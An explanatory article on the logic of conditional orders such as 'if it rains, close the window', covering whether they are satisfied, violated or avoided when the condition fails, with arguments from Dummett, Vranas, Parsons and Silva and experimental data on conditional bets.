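# Conditional imperatives and when standing orders are satisfied or violated

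## Orders that depend on a condition

A conditional imperative is a sentence that gives an order with a condition attached, such as "if it rains, close the window". Such sentences are common in recipes, medical instructions, contracts and battle plans. "Order" here includes requests, directions and suggestions as well as commands from a superior, as Parsons explains in *Imperative conditionals* (2015). Philosophers, linguists and logicians study these sentences because it is surprisingly hard to say what one of them requires. The difficulty appears when one lists the possible outcomes. The example has four, since it either rains or stays dry and the window ends up either closed or open.

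| Weather | Window | Status of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Closed | Satisfied |
| Rain | Left open | Violated |
| No rain | Closed | Disputed |
| No rain | Left open | Disputed |

Everyone agrees that when it rains, a person satisfies the order by closing the window and violates it by leaving the window open. The disagreement is about whether the order is satisfied when it doesn't rain. Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, calls the order "avoided" in this case, meaning that it is neither satisfied nor violated. The philosopher Michael Dummett argued in 1959 that the order is satisfied whenever its condition fails. On both views, the person has not violated the order.

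Parsons lays out the same four cases for "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine", in which the troops either attack or don't, in fine weather or bad. Under the plain order "Attack at dawn!", the troops comply if they attack and fail to comply if they don't, whatever the weather. Adding the condition makes only the two bad-weather cases unclear. One popular answer is that the troops comply in both, and another is that the order has no effect on them.

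### Satisfied or violated, not true or false

You can check whether the statement "The window is closed" is true by looking at the window. Someone told "Close the window" may refuse or ask why, but it would be baffling to reply "that's false." Most philosophers therefore hold that orders are neither true nor false, though Vranas points out that some disagree.

This creates a problem known as Jørgensen's dilemma, after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen. Logic ordinarily deals with things that can be true or false, and an argument is valid when the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. Yet people also reason with orders. In an example from Vranas, a restaurant sign forbids entry to anyone who lacks a reservation or proper dress. A bystander tells a well-dressed guest not to go in if she has no reservation, and explains that this follows from the sign. It does seem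 to follow, but the usual definition of validity cannot explain why, because neither the sign nor the bystander's instruction can be true or false.

The standard solution is to evaluate orders by whether they are satisfied rather than whether they are true. An order is satisfied when what it requires happens. A conditional order is violated when its condition holds and nobody does what it requires. We can then describe an order by its compliance conditions, the circumstances in which someone complies with it, much as we describe a statement by its truth conditions. Satisfaction does not depend on motive. If the order is to shut the window when there is a storm, someone who shuts it during a storm only to keep out the noise still satisfies the order.

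If inferences between orders are judged by satisfaction instead of truth, then how we classify an order whose condition fails affects which orders follow from which. On the obvious test, one order follows from another if satisfying the other guarantees satisfying it. Vranas argues against this test with an example. A university's website reads "if your score is at least 600, apply", which seems to imply "if your score is at least 700, apply". An applicant with a score of 650 who applies satisfies the first order, but the condition of the second fails for her. If an order whose condition fails is neither satisfied nor violated, she has not satisfied the second order, so the inference fails the test even though it seems valid.

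Counting a conditional order as satisfied when its condition is false makes the inference valid, but it also makes "apply" entail every order that begins "if you don't apply", however absurd the rest of the order is. Anyone who satisfies "apply" makes that condition false and so satisfies the conditional order.

### The sentence, the order and its force

People often confuse three things: the words, the order they give, and whether that order binds anyone. Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, distinguishes imperative sentences from what speakers typically express with them, as others distinguish a declarative sentence from the proposition it expresses. "Enter" and the French "Entrez" are two sentences that give the same order. A speaker can also give an order by saying "You will now leave", although the sentence is grammatically a prediction. "Marry in haste and repent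 at leisure" is in the imperative mood but gives no order, since its point is that hasty marriages end in regret.

A speaker can also use the same sentence to give different orders on different occasions. "If it rains, close the window" might apply only to this afternoon, or it might be a standing rule of the house. When people disagree about whether someone satisfied the order, they sometimes disagree only about which order the speaker gave.

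Whether an order is in force is separate from whether it is satisfied. On Vranas's account, an order is binding when the person has a reason to do what it requires. Other philosophers use "valid", "legitimate" or "authoritative" for roughly the same idea. If a stranger shouts from the pavement that you must close your window, you satisfy the order by closing it, even if you had no reason to obey. A landlord's rule may be in force while the tenant violates it every week.

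The distinction matters most when the condition is false. If the landlord has told the tenant to close the window when it rains, the order can remain in force through a month without rain, even though it requires nothing during that month. Some philosophers deny this and hold that a conditional imperative gives no order when its condition is false. Vranas finds that unnatural, because a friend who advises you to marry a man if he proposes has given you conditional advice even if the man never proposes.

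### Conditions, consequents and the material conditional

In an order of the form "if A, do B", A is the condition, which logicians call the antecedent, and B is the consequent. In "if it rains, close the window", the condition is that it rains and the consequent is to close the window. The terms come from the study of conditional statements, such as "if it rains, the window will be closed", where both parts are statements. In a conditional order, the condition can be true or false, but the consequent is an order and can be neither.

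Not every sentence of the form "if A, do B" gives a conditional order. Vranas observes that "If you want water to boil, heat it to 100°C" normally conveys a fact about water. Conditional orders also differ from Immanuel Kant's hypothetical imperatives, which bind only people who have a certain aim. "Don't smoke" may bind you only if you care about your health, even though it states no condition. "If you make a promise, keep it" is conditional, but it may bind everyone who makes a promise, whatever they want.

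In the third part of *Compliance and Command*, the philosopher Fine distinguishes an objective reading of the condition, which depends on how things are, from a subjective reading, which depends on what the person knows or is otherwise aware of. Someone working in a windowless basement while it rains has violated the order on the objective reading, but perhaps not on the subjective one. Fine points out that the two readings coincide when people know the facts that bear on what they should do, and that an order is useful as a guide only if they know those facts. For example, an order to thank the gods if the Continuum Hypothesis, an unsettled question about the sizes of infinite sets, is true would not help anyone who cannot find out whether it is.

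Much of the debate about conditional orders draws on an older debate about conditional statements, especially the simplest theory of what "if" means. On that theory, which Gottlob Frege built into modern logic in 1879, the truth of "if A, then B" depends only on whether A and B are each true. This "if", called the material conditional, makes the statement false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case, so the statement is equivalent to "not A, or B".

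| A: it rains | B: the window is closed | If A, then B (material conditional) |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

The last two rows surprise most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) presents an argument for them that starts from a sentence nobody disputes: "if it's a square, it has four sides", said about a figure no one has seen. The sentence is true whether the figure turns out to be a square, an oblong or a triangle. If it is an oblong, the condition is false and the consequent is true; if it is a triangle, both are false. If the truth of a conditional statement depends only on the truth of its parts, then every conditional statement must be true in those two rows.

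The weak point is the "if" at the start of that last step. Suppose somebody says "if you touch that wire, you will get a shock", and you leave the wire alone. The truth table makes the remark true simply because you didn't touch the wire, even if the wire was dead. Critics object that its truth ought to depend on the state of the wire. Defenders can answer that people have little use for an "if" whose condition they know to be false, so intuitions about such cases count for little. That answer is weaker when the condition is merely unlikely, because people constantly accept some such conditionals and reject others. The truth-table theory still has supporters, and *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) defends it as an account of lawlike conditional statements.

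Politzer, Over and Baratgin (2010), in *Betting on conditionals*, studied laypeople's judgments. They showed 178 French speakers, recruited in a public library, a set of chips that were square or round and black or white. They then presented the sentence "if the chip is square then it is black", which was about a chip drawn at random. Some participants judged the sentence, and others judged a one-euro bet that a fictional character, Mary, had made on it. The researchers then told participants to suppose that the chip was round, so that the condition failed.

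When participants could choose a middle option, 52% of those judging the sentence chose "neither true nor false", and 79% of those judging the bet said it was off. When they had only two options, 47% of those judging the sentence called it false and 37% called it true, while 40% of those judging the bet said that Mary had lost and 13% said that she had won. Some participants refused to choose and wrote that a round chip was irrelevant.

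The truth table predicts "true" and "won" in all of these cases, but most participants gave a different answer. It is uncertain how far this carries over to orders, because no one in the experiment judged an order. The gap between 52% and 79% shows that people treated a failed condition differently in a statement and in a bet, and they may treat it differently again in a command.

### One occasion or many

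Someone who tells a person on the way out of the door to "take an umbrella if it is raining" means this outing and this weather. "Take an umbrella if it rains" can instead be standing advice for any number of days and perhaps any number of people. Both examples are Fine's, and the small change of tense is often the only outward sign of the difference. A one-off conditional order has one occasion on which its condition either holds or fails. A standing order stays in force and applies every time its condition holds, and each such occurrence is called a trigger.

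The four cases in the window table describe a single occasion, which is enough to judge a one-off order. A house rule about the window applies every day, so the four cases arise again each day, and we must also decide how the daily verdicts affect the verdict on the rule as a whole.

Three questions about conditional orders therefore need answers. People who instruct software agents face the same questions. An instruction such as "if a test fails, stop and report it" is a conditional order, and whoever writes it has to know what counts as carrying it out.

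Orders that depend on a condition raise three questions. The first is what status an order such as "if it rains, close the window" has on a dry day. The second arises when the person who receives the order has some control over the condition. Someone told "if you go out, wear your coat" can stay at home, and a student told to report any failed test to her parents can avoid taking tests. Preventing the condition might count as complying with the order, escaping it, or a kind of cheating. The third question concerns orders that apply repeatedly. If a tenant told to close the window whenever it rains does so on nine rainy days and forgets on the tenth, she may have violated the order outright, or satisfied it nine times and violated it once. It is also not obvious whether the dry days in between should be counted.

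## Reading the order as a command to make a conditional true

The simplest way to settle the dry-day cases is to treat "if it rains, close the window" as an unconditional order to make the statement "if it rains, you close the window" true. According to the truth table for "if", that statement is true on every dry day, so the order is satisfied on those days whether the window is open or closed. We can call this the material reading, after the material conditional.

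Few people find that verdict natural. But it follows from assumptions that look harmless, and Dummett offered three further arguments for it.

### The case for the material reading

The reasoning, which Parsons sets out before criticising it, equates the content of an order with its compliance conditions. The troops comply with "Attack at dawn!" exactly when "you attack at dawn" is true. If every order matches a statement in this way, the troops comply with "attack at dawn if the weather is fine" whenever "if the weather is fine, you attack at dawn" is true. By the truth table, that covers every case except fine weather without an attack.

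An advantage of this account is that "if" means the same thing in orders as in statements. Someone who gives it a special meaning in orders has to explain why speakers notice no change when they move between orders and statements. The account also covers orders with "unless" or "if and only if" without additions, because those expressions have truth tables too.

The approach is nearly as old as the modern logic of orders. In 1939 the American philosophers Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey evaluated orders by whether they are satisfied. Vranas cites their paper in connection with the view that the logic of orders matches the logic of statements, with "satisfied" in place of "true". If the match is exact, the truth table for "if" also applies to orders, and a conditional order is satisfied whenever its condition is false.

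A pattern of inference also seems to support the material reading. Silva (2023), in *Making Conditional Speech Acts in the Material Way*, observes that from "close the door, or leave now" we can apparently infer "if you don't close the door, leave now". The same pattern works with statements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if all you know about two balls in a bag is that at least one is red, you can infer that if the first isn't red, the second is.

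Suppose the pattern is always valid. Then "not A, or B" entails "if A, then B". "If A, then B" also entails "not A, or B", because it can't be true when A is true and B is false. So the two are equivalent, and "not A, or B" is what the material conditional means.

The proof works only if the pattern holds in every case, though, which is doubtful. By the usual rules of logic, "A" entails "A or B", so "post the letter" should entail "post the letter or burn it". It doesn't seem to, as Piwek (2000) notes in *Imperatives, Commitment and Action* when describing a puzzle attributed to a 1941 paper by Alf Ross. Silva's pattern would take us further, to "if you don't post the letter, burn it", which nobody orders by saying "post the letter".

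The door example sounds valid because the speaker is really offering a choice between closing the door and leaving. The same happens with statements. Someone who believes that John is in the pub has to accept that he is in the pub or the library but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, can reasonably reject "if he's not in the pub, he's in the library".

### Dummett's three arguments

In his 1959 paper "Truth", Dummett argued against a comparison between conditional orders and bets. Suppose someone bets that you will marry a certain man if he proposes. If he never proposes, the bet is off and nobody wins or loses. Some philosophers, including Vranas, think conditional orders work the same way. Dummett thought they don't, especially when the person who receives the order can control whether the condition holds.

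His best-known example is the order "if you go out, wear your coat", given to a child. The argument has three premises:

1. The child can't find the coat and stays in so as to comply with the order.
2. A child who stays in for that reason does comply with it.
3. To comply with an order is to satisfy it.

It follows that the order is satisfied although its condition is false.

Vranas rejects the third premise, citing a 1971 discussion by the philosopher David Holdcroft. "Complying" with an order can mean doing what it requires or merely not violating it. The child complies in the weaker sense, which doesn't settle whether the order is satisfied.

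This reply is convincing because much of the argument's force comes from the child's good intentions. A second child who has the same order and stays in to watch television also makes the condition false. If satisfaction doesn't depend on motive, either both children have satisfied the order or neither has, and the second child doesn't seem to have carried out anything.

Piwek's example supports the same conclusion. Someone told "say hello to John, if you meet him" could make the corresponding conditional true by taking care never to meet John. On the material reading, this would count as acting in accordance with the order, which Piwek regards as a mark against that reading. As in Dummett's example, the person makes the condition false by choice, but Dummett's child is trying to respect the order and the person avoiding John probably isn't.

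In 1975, Anthony Kenny raised a further complication about how to word the material reading. Suppose a friend tells you "if he proposes, marry him", and he never proposes, though you did nothing to prevent it. Kenny argued that you have not satisfied the order "make it the case that if he proposes you marry him", because you didn't make anything the case. So even if your friend's order is satisfied whenever he doesn't propose, it can't be the same as this one.

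Vranas answers that "if he proposes, marry him" could still mean the same as "let it be the case that if he proposes you marry him", which doesn't require you to bring anything about. A defender of the material reading has good reason to choose this wording. If every order is either satisfied or violated, an order to make the conditional true is violated whenever you don't make it true, and nobody would say that you violated your friend's advice because a man failed to propose.

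Dummett next argues that "if you go out, wear your coat" is the same order as "don't go out without wearing your coat". The prohibition has no condition, and a child who stays in has plainly satisfied it. If the two sentences express the same order, the child has also satisfied the conditional order.

Vranas denies that they give the same order, again citing Holdcroft. If the child puts her coat on and then stays in, she has satisfied the prohibition, but it seems wrong to say that she has satisfied "if you go out, wear your coat". This example is unlikely to persuade Dummett, because wearing a coat indoors is one of the disputed cases, and anyone who thinks the orders are the same will say that she satisfied both.

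Vranas can also reply, more safely, that his view requires only some sentences of the form "if A, do B" to give orders that can be neither satisfied nor violated. Perhaps the coat order is a prohibition in different words. The window order is a better candidate for a truly conditional order, since "don't let it rain without closing the window" is a strange thing to tell anyone.

The remaining argument is meant to cover orders like "If it rains, close the window", whose condition is outside the person's control. The person isn't liable to punishment and has no right to a reward, whether it stays dry or it rains and he closes the window. Because the consequences are the same in both cases, Dummett called the distinction between them "void of significance". Bets are different, because a winner collects money and nobody collects anything when the bet is off.

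The consequences are not always the same, however. A parent might promise a child a pound for closing the window when it rains, and the child earns nothing on a dry day. Dummett could say that the pound is part of a separate bargain, not the order. But one could say the same about punishment, which also depends on arrangements beyond what the order requires.

Vranas remarks that Dummett grants that the distinction exists when he argues that it doesn't matter. Vranas's main reply is that logic needs the distinction even where it has no consequences for the person who receives the order.

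### Turning the order round

The orders "if it rains, close the window" and "if you don't close the window, let it not rain", taken to concern the same moment, look very different. The table gives their status in each of the four cases, first on the material reading and then with avoidance as a separate status.

| Weather and window | Either order, on the material reading | "If it rains, close the window", with avoidance | "If you don't close the window, let it not rain", with avoidance |
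|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, closed | Satisfied | Satisfied | Avoided |
| Rain, left open | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| No rain, closed | Satisfied | Avoided | Avoided |
| No rain, left open | Satisfied | Avoided | Satisfied |

On the material reading, the two orders have the same status in every case, so their satisfaction conditions are the same. With avoidance added, their statuses differ in the first and last rows.

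Logicians call the reversed sentence, "if not B, then not A", the contrapositive of "if A, then B". With the material conditional, both are false only when A is true and B is false, so they are equivalent. This is harmless for many statements. For example, "if it's a square, it has four sides" and "if it doesn't have four sides, it isn't a square" do seem equivalent.

Parsons shows that it is odd to treat a conditional order as equivalent to its contrapositive. The contrapositive of "attack at dawn if the weather is fine" is "let the weather not be fine if you do not attack". The original tells the troops to attack depending on the weather, whereas the contrapositive seems to tell them to change the weather depending on whether they attack. Parsons calls this the asymmetry of conditional commands, and he argues that reading the order as a command to make a conditional true can't account for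 it.

One might instead attribute the problem to the material conditional's truth table. Some philosophers think that even ordinary conditional statements are not equivalent to their contrapositives. If they are right, an order could still be a command to make a conditional true, as long as the conditional isn't the material one.

Parsons replies that the difficulty would remain. Whatever "if" means, there must be some circumstances in which the troops comply without attacking; otherwise the order would simply be to attack. Those circumstances presumably share some feature W, probably to do with the weather. The troops could then carry out a command to make the conditional true either by attacking or by bringing about W. Such a command would not require them to treat W as given and decide whether to attack on that basis.

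Another possible explanation is that the asymmetry has nothing to do with "if". Troops can decide whether to attack but can't change the weather, so of course we hear the order as being about attacking. Parsons tests this by imagining that the troops have a weather machine. The asymmetry still seems to him to be there, although he concedes that intuitions about science fiction may be unreliable. He therefore offers a more ordinary pair of orders:

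- Run if you see the tiger.
- See the tiger only if you run.

You violate either of these only by seeing the tiger and not running. On the material reading they are equivalent. Yet the first tells you when to run and leaves what you see up to you, while the second restricts what you may see and leaves running up to you. You have at least some control over both seeing the tiger and running, so a difference in control doesn't seem to explain the contrast.

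A critic could deny that the two are equivalent by taking the second to mean "don't see the tiger if you don't run" and rejecting contraposition. But Parsons points out that the critic then abandons the claim that the asymmetry is an illusion and goes back to blaming the truth table.

The tiger example is not perfectly balanced, because people usually have more control over running than over what they see. "Wear a tie if you wear a jacket" and "wear a jacket only if you wear a tie" make a fairer comparison. Someone wearing a jacket and no tie would still naturally respond to the first by fetching a tie and to the second by taking off the jacket. But the difference is weaker, and either response would be acceptable under either order. Control probably explains part of the difference we hear in the weather example. Parsons is not entirely sure what to think about the asymmetry and says only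 that it provides a case to be answered.

If the asymmetry is real, an order is more than the set of circumstances in which someone complies with it, because two different orders can share the same set. The material reading then can't be a full account of what a conditional order means. It could still be right about dry days, since someone could hold that a conditional order has a direction, from the condition to the action, and is also satisfied whenever the condition fails. Vranas argues that this person would have to add the direction separately, whereas the separate status of avoidance already reflects it.

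Speakers' preferences give another reason to doubt that they are asking for the truth of a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who has entered a competition with a very small chance of winning and wants you to tell Fred straight away if she wins. Of the outcomes in which she wins, she prefers the one in which you tell Fred to the one in which you say nothing. But she doesn't necessarily prefer "either I don't win, or you tell Fred" to be true rather than false. If it is true, that is most likely because she lost, and she would much rather win and have Fred hear late than lose.

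If she turns her wish into an order and says "if I win, tell Fred straight away", it would be odd to interpret her as ordering something that her own defeat would satisfy. People often give orders that others can satisfy in unwelcome ways, so this is not decisive. But a defender of the material reading can't appeal to the speaker's wishes to explain why the order has the content that reading gives it.

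### Other meanings of "if"

Some philosophers want the truth of "if you touch that wire, you will get a shock" to depend on the state of the wire, so they need a way to evaluate the statement when nobody touches it. Robert Stalnaker proposed an influential one in 1968. On his account, the statement is true if you get a shock in the possible situation where you touch the wire and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. Philosophers call this situation the nearest possible world in which you touch the wire.

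For orders, however, this proposal gives worse results in the dry-day cases, since it implies that people can violate an order whose condition never comes about.

Parsons gives an example that he credits to Jack Marley-Payne. You are ordered to attack at dawn if the weather is fine. You hear a forecast of certain rain, so you take a powerful sleeping pill, and in the morning it does rain. On an account like Stalnaker's, "you will attack at dawn if the weather is fine" is false, because you would have slept through dawn even in fine weather. If the order was to make that statement true, you disobeyed it, but intuitively you didn't. Parsons concludes that either "if" is closer to the material conditional than it is on such accounts, or a conditional order is not a command to make a conditional statement true.

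The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar objection with the order "if it rains, take your umbrella". Suppose you have forgotten the order, or are inclined to ignore it, and the day stays dry. In the nearest possible world in which it rains, you leave the umbrella at home, so on Stalnaker's account you have disobeyed. By the same reasoning, you could promise to see the doctor if the pain gets worse, and break that promise even though the pain gets better. The objection is that orders and promises govern what you actually do, not what you do in other possible worlds.

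Some cases seem to support the opposite view, such as that of a night watchman who is told to call the police if the alarm goes off and sleeps through a quiet night. His employer could reasonably complain that he wouldn't have called if the alarm had gone off. The most plausible explanation is that a watchman is also under an unconditional order to stay awake, which he violated. He didn't violate the order about the police. If the employer had hired him for some other job and told him only to call the police if he heard the alarm, there would be much less to complain about.

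The sleeping soldier is easier to excuse than the watchman because the forecast was certain. If there had been a real chance of fine weather, his officers could fairly have called him reckless, even if it rained in the end. That criticism too would be about how he prepared for the order, and it should not be part of the conditions for satisfying the order.

The material conditional is therefore the best choice within the general approach. On its truth table, neither the soldier nor the person without an umbrella has violated an order, which is correct. The further claim that both have satisfied their orders remains in dispute.

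### Keeping the material "if" without the command

Silva defends the material conditional for orders in a way that avoids some of these problems. On his account, someone who says "if you go out, wear your coat" asserts a conditional whose second part is a command, roughly "either you don't go out, or you must wear your coat", rather than commanding that a conditional be true. Silva argues that a command applied to the whole conditional would no longer be a conditional command.

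He supports this with an example in which a mother tells her son to wear his coat if he goes out, and the son stays at home. Nobody would say that she gave no order. She asserted a connection between going out and having to wear the coat, and only going out without the coat would break it.

The same separation lets Silva deal with bets. Suppose someone says of a new animal at the zoo, "if it's a gorilla, I bet its name is Magilla", and the animal turns out not to be a gorilla. Critics object that the truth table makes the conditional true, so the speaker ought to win. Silva replies that the conditional can be true without anyone winning, because the conditional is not the bet.

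If a conditional order is an assertion, it can be true or false, and Silva accepts this consequence. He also argues that commands, questions and promises are all assertions, though most philosophers deny this about commands. Part of his evidence is that conditional orders appear in ordinary arguments. For example, he infers that a man wasn't late from the order not to let him in if he is late and the fact that you let him in. This inference is invalid, because the man may have been late and you may have violated the order. To conclude that he wasn't late, we would need to know that you were allowed to let him in, or at least that you obeyed.

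Silva's account also no longer supports the verdict that made the material reading controversial. Silva discusses a nurse who is ordered to change a patient's dressing if the patient survives the night, and who kills the patient. Silva writes that the nurse would execute the order only by changing the dressing, and would disregard it only by failing to do so while the patient was alive. The same distinction applies to the coat order. A child who stays in makes the conditional true but neither executes nor disregards the order. Vranas calls such an order avoided.

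## Reading the order as neither satisfied nor violated when the condition fails

A child who is told to wear her coat if she goes out, but stays in, has gone out neither with her coat nor without it. Vranas treats this as a third outcome, separate from satisfying or violating the order, and in 2008 he built a logic of orders around it.

### Orders as pairs

Many earlier accounts, such as R. M. Hare's in 1952, split an order into two factors, one showing that the speaker is ordering something and the other describing what is ordered. Vranas objects that a single description is either true or false, so the order must be either satisfied or violated. An order that can be avoided, meaning neither satisfied nor violated, needs two descriptions.

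He therefore represents an order as a pair (S, V). S is the proposition that the order is satisfied, and V is the proposition that it is violated. They must be incompatible, because nobody can both satisfy and violate the same order. But both can be false, in which case the order is avoided.

It helps to think of a proposition as the set of situations in which it is true. The window example has four situations. The plain order "close the window" is satisfied in the two where the window ends up closed and violated in the two where it ends up open, so every situation belongs to one set or the other. For "if it rains, close the window", each set has only one member:

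- S: it rains and the window ends up closed.
- V: it rains and the window ends up open.

The two dry situations belong to neither set. Vranas calls the union of S and V the order's "context". Here the context is that it rains, so anyone who knows the pair can work out the condition.

Vranas identifies an order with a pair of sets because it is convenient, as mathematicians do when they identify the number zero with the empty set. He doesn't claim that an order really is such a pair. If a father orders his son to be at the airport by three and the mother only requests it, the method treats these as the same order, because the same events would satisfy or violate both. The pair also can't rank one violation above another, as a fallback order such as "don't smoke, but if you do, smoke little" requires.

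However, we can recover the material reading from the pair, because the three situations in which nobody violates the window order are exactly those in which the material conditional is true. Vranas (2011), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, defines "obeyed" as "not violated", without claiming to follow everyday usage. In this sense, a tenant obeys the window order on a dry day but doesn't satisfy it.

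Part of the disagreement with Dummett is then about words, since "satisfying" an order in Dummett's sense is close to "obeying" it in Vranas's. But on Vranas's account the window order and its contrapositive still differ in when they are satisfied, even though they are obeyed in the same three situations.

Which orders follow from which can also depend on whether inference must preserve satisfaction or obedience. People disagree about whether "if it rains, close the window" implies "if it rains and thunders, close the window". Satisfying the shorter order doesn't guarantee satisfying the longer one, because it may rain without thundering, and then the longer order is neither satisfied nor violated. But obeying the shorter order does guarantee obeying the longer one. Vranas concludes that a theory of valid inference can't simply appeal to people's intuitions about examples like this.

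### Adding a condition and negating an order

Vranas's rule for attaching a condition P to an order (S, V) is:

P → (S, V) = (P ∩ S, P ∩ V)

The symbol ∩ stands for the situations that two sets have in common. For the window order, P is the set of situations where it rains, S is the set where the window ends up closed, and V is the set where it ends up open. The rule keeps only the rainy situations in each of S and V, which gives the pair above.

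The table below, which Vranas takes from a 1946 paper by Storer, covers every case.

| | Consequent satisfied | Consequent avoided | Consequent violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition true | Satisfied | Avoided | Violated |
| Condition false | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

The middle column covers orders whose consequent has its own condition, such as "if you're at home, then if it rains, close the window". Applying the rule twice means this order can be satisfied or violated only when you are at home and it rains. It therefore has the same satisfaction and violation conditions as "if you're at home and it rains, close the window", which is what the nested order seems to mean.

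To negate an order, Vranas swaps the members of the pair, so the negation of (S, V) is (V, S). "Close the window" becomes "don't close the window". The conditional order "if it rains, close the window" is (P ∩ S, P ∩ V), and swapping its members gives (P ∩ V, P ∩ S). By the rule for conditions, that is P → (V, S), or "if it rains, don't close the window". The negation therefore has the same condition as the original order.

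This agrees with ordinary speech. If one parent says "if it rains, close the window" and the other says "no, don't", the second parent wants the window left open if it rains.

The material reading gives a stranger result. It counts the order as violated when it rains and the window stays open, and as satisfied in the other three situations. If negating the order swaps satisfaction and violation, the negated order is satisfied only when it rains and the window stays open, so the second parent would be demanding rain.

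Vranas compares three possible negations of "if you do A, do B". Each column of the table starts with the status of the original order.

| Original: "If you do A, do B" | Satisfied | Avoided | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you do A, don't do B" | Violated | Avoided | Satisfied |
| "Don't do both A and B" | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| "Do A but not B" | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |

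The three negations differ only in the middle column. Vranas treats "if you do A, don't do B" as the basic negation, partly because negating it again restores the original order. The other two turn a conditional order into an unconditional one, and the condition can't be recovered. "Do A but not B" can also require something of a person from whom the original order required nothing. For example, negating "if he proposes, marry him" in this way produces an order that requires him to propose.

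A defender of the material reading could answer that conditional statements behave the same way. People who disagree with "if it rains, he'll come" usually say "if it rains, he won't", not "it will rain and he won't come". But this suggests that the material conditional is also wrong for statements, which doesn't help the material reading of orders.

### Names for the third status

Several earlier writers also gave orders with failed conditions a separate status. Vranas reports that Rescher called such an order "bypassed" in 1966, Sosa called it "neutral" in several works of the 1960s, Kenny called it "void" in 1975, and Hamblin called it "inapplicable" in 1987. The term "inoperative" also appears in the literature.

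Vranas treats these as different words for the same case, and on a dry day they all mean that the order is neither satisfied nor violated. But they have different connotations. "Avoided" suggests that somebody avoided something, although the tenant did nothing to keep the rain away. "Void" suggests that no order is left, as when a contract is void, while "inapplicable" suggests that the order still exists but has nothing to apply to. These writers differ more substantially over how to combine several conditional orders into one.

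Some logicians reject the third status altogether. Vranas names Hector-Neri Castañeda and Brian Chellas, who allowed orders only two values.

### Bets and promises

Vranas's main argument for the third status compares orders with bets. If you bet that the material conditional "if it rains, the window will be closed" is true, you win on a dry day. If you instead bet, on condition that it rains, that the window will be closed, the bet is off on a dry day and you get your stake back. The two bets pay differently, so they are different bets. Vranas holds that ordering someone to make a conditional true differs in the same way from giving a conditional order.

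The comparison shows that both kinds of order are possible, but not which kind people give when they say "if it rains, close the window". Bettors need to know who gets the money in every case, so they have a reason to agree in advance about dry days. People giving orders seldom have such a reason, because they have nothing to collect on a dry day. This is close to Dummett's objection that the distinction matters for bets but not for orders.

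Promises are more like orders. A promise binds one person, who often controls the condition, and usually only breaking it has consequences. Vranas says that when you promise to marry a man if he proposes, and he never does, you have neither kept nor broken your promise. He cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who finds it more natural to say that you don't have to keep the promise. Vranas also mentions that Wilfrid Sellars disagrees.

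Promises provide less independent evidence about orders because the two are so similar. Anyone who thinks a child satisfies the coat order by staying in will probably also think that by staying in she would keep a promise to wear her coat.

Suppose a man promises a hundred friends that he will lend them money if they ask, and nobody asks. He can honestly say that he has never broken a promise, but it would be misleading for him to boast that he has kept a hundred. Defenders of the material reading can explain this by saying that he kept them too easily for it to be worth mentioning, but it is simpler to say that he had no occasion to keep them.

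### Experiments on bets and statements

The comparison with bets assumes that people treat a conditional bet as off when its condition fails. Most participants in the study by Politzer and colleagues treated it that way. The researchers were testing an idea from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who helped found the modern theory of probability as degree of belief. In the 1930s de Finetti proposed a truth table in which "if A, then B" has the same truth value as B when A is true and is void when A is false.

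The same study had another test, which didn't mention a third option. There were seven chips: three black squares, one white square, two black circles and one white circle. Before asking about round chips, the researchers asked for Mary's chances of winning and losing her bet that the chip, if square, was black. The answers depend on how one treats the three round chips:

| Treatment of round chips | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Participants who gave this answer |
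|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, because the bet is off | 3/4 | 1/4 | 61% |
| Counted as losses | 3/7 | 4/7 | 17% |
| Counted as wins (material conditional) | 6/7 | 1/7 | 2% |

Other participants judged the chances that the sentence itself was true or false, and the results were similar. In this group, 69% gave the answer that ignores round chips and 2% gave the answer that follows from the material conditional. Politzer and colleagues repeated the study with 234 psychology students and found the same trends.

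Nakamura, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, gave the task to 175 Chinese and 197 Japanese undergraduates. They expected cultural differences, because some psychologists think East Asians pay more attention to the whole context of a problem. The table compares their results with the French ones for participants who could choose a middle option. It gives the percentage who chose the same answer for black and white round chips.

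| Answer when the chip is round | French | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet called off | 79% | 80% | 75% |
| Bet won | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| Bet lost | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Statement neither true nor false | 52% | 63% | 54% |
| Statement true | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Statement false | 28% | 13% | 19% |

In all three countries, most people treated the bet as called off when the chip was round, and very few treated it as won. None of the differences between countries in this part of the study was statistically significant.

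The countries did differ when participants estimated Mary's chances. Only 37% of the Chinese and 36% of the Japanese participants gave her a 3/4 chance of winning and a 1/4 chance of losing. Some answered 3/7 and 1/7 instead, including 11% of the Chinese and 15% of the Japanese participants who judged bets. Nakamura and colleagues note that 3/7 and 1/7 don't add up to 1 and suggest that Easterners may be more tolerant of contradiction.

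But there is no contradiction if the bet can be won, lost or void. Three of the seven chips win the bet, one loses it, and the three round chips make it void. These participants seem to have included the round chips in the total without counting them as wins or losses, which fits well with treating a void bet as a third result.

The results were less clear for a harder question. The researchers told some participants to suppose that the chip was black and asked how likely Mary was to lose. If a round chip calls off the bet, she can't lose, because a black square wins and a black circle calls off the bet. Yet 59% of the French and 64% of the Chinese participants said 2/5, which is the answer if the two black circles count as losses. Among the Japanese participants, 53% said zero.

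Politzer and colleagues suggest that people saw a cancelled bet as a missed opportunity. The bet favoured Mary, who would gain 29 cents on average from a one-euro stake. If they are right, this finding may not apply to orders, since a tenant usually loses nothing when it doesn't rain.

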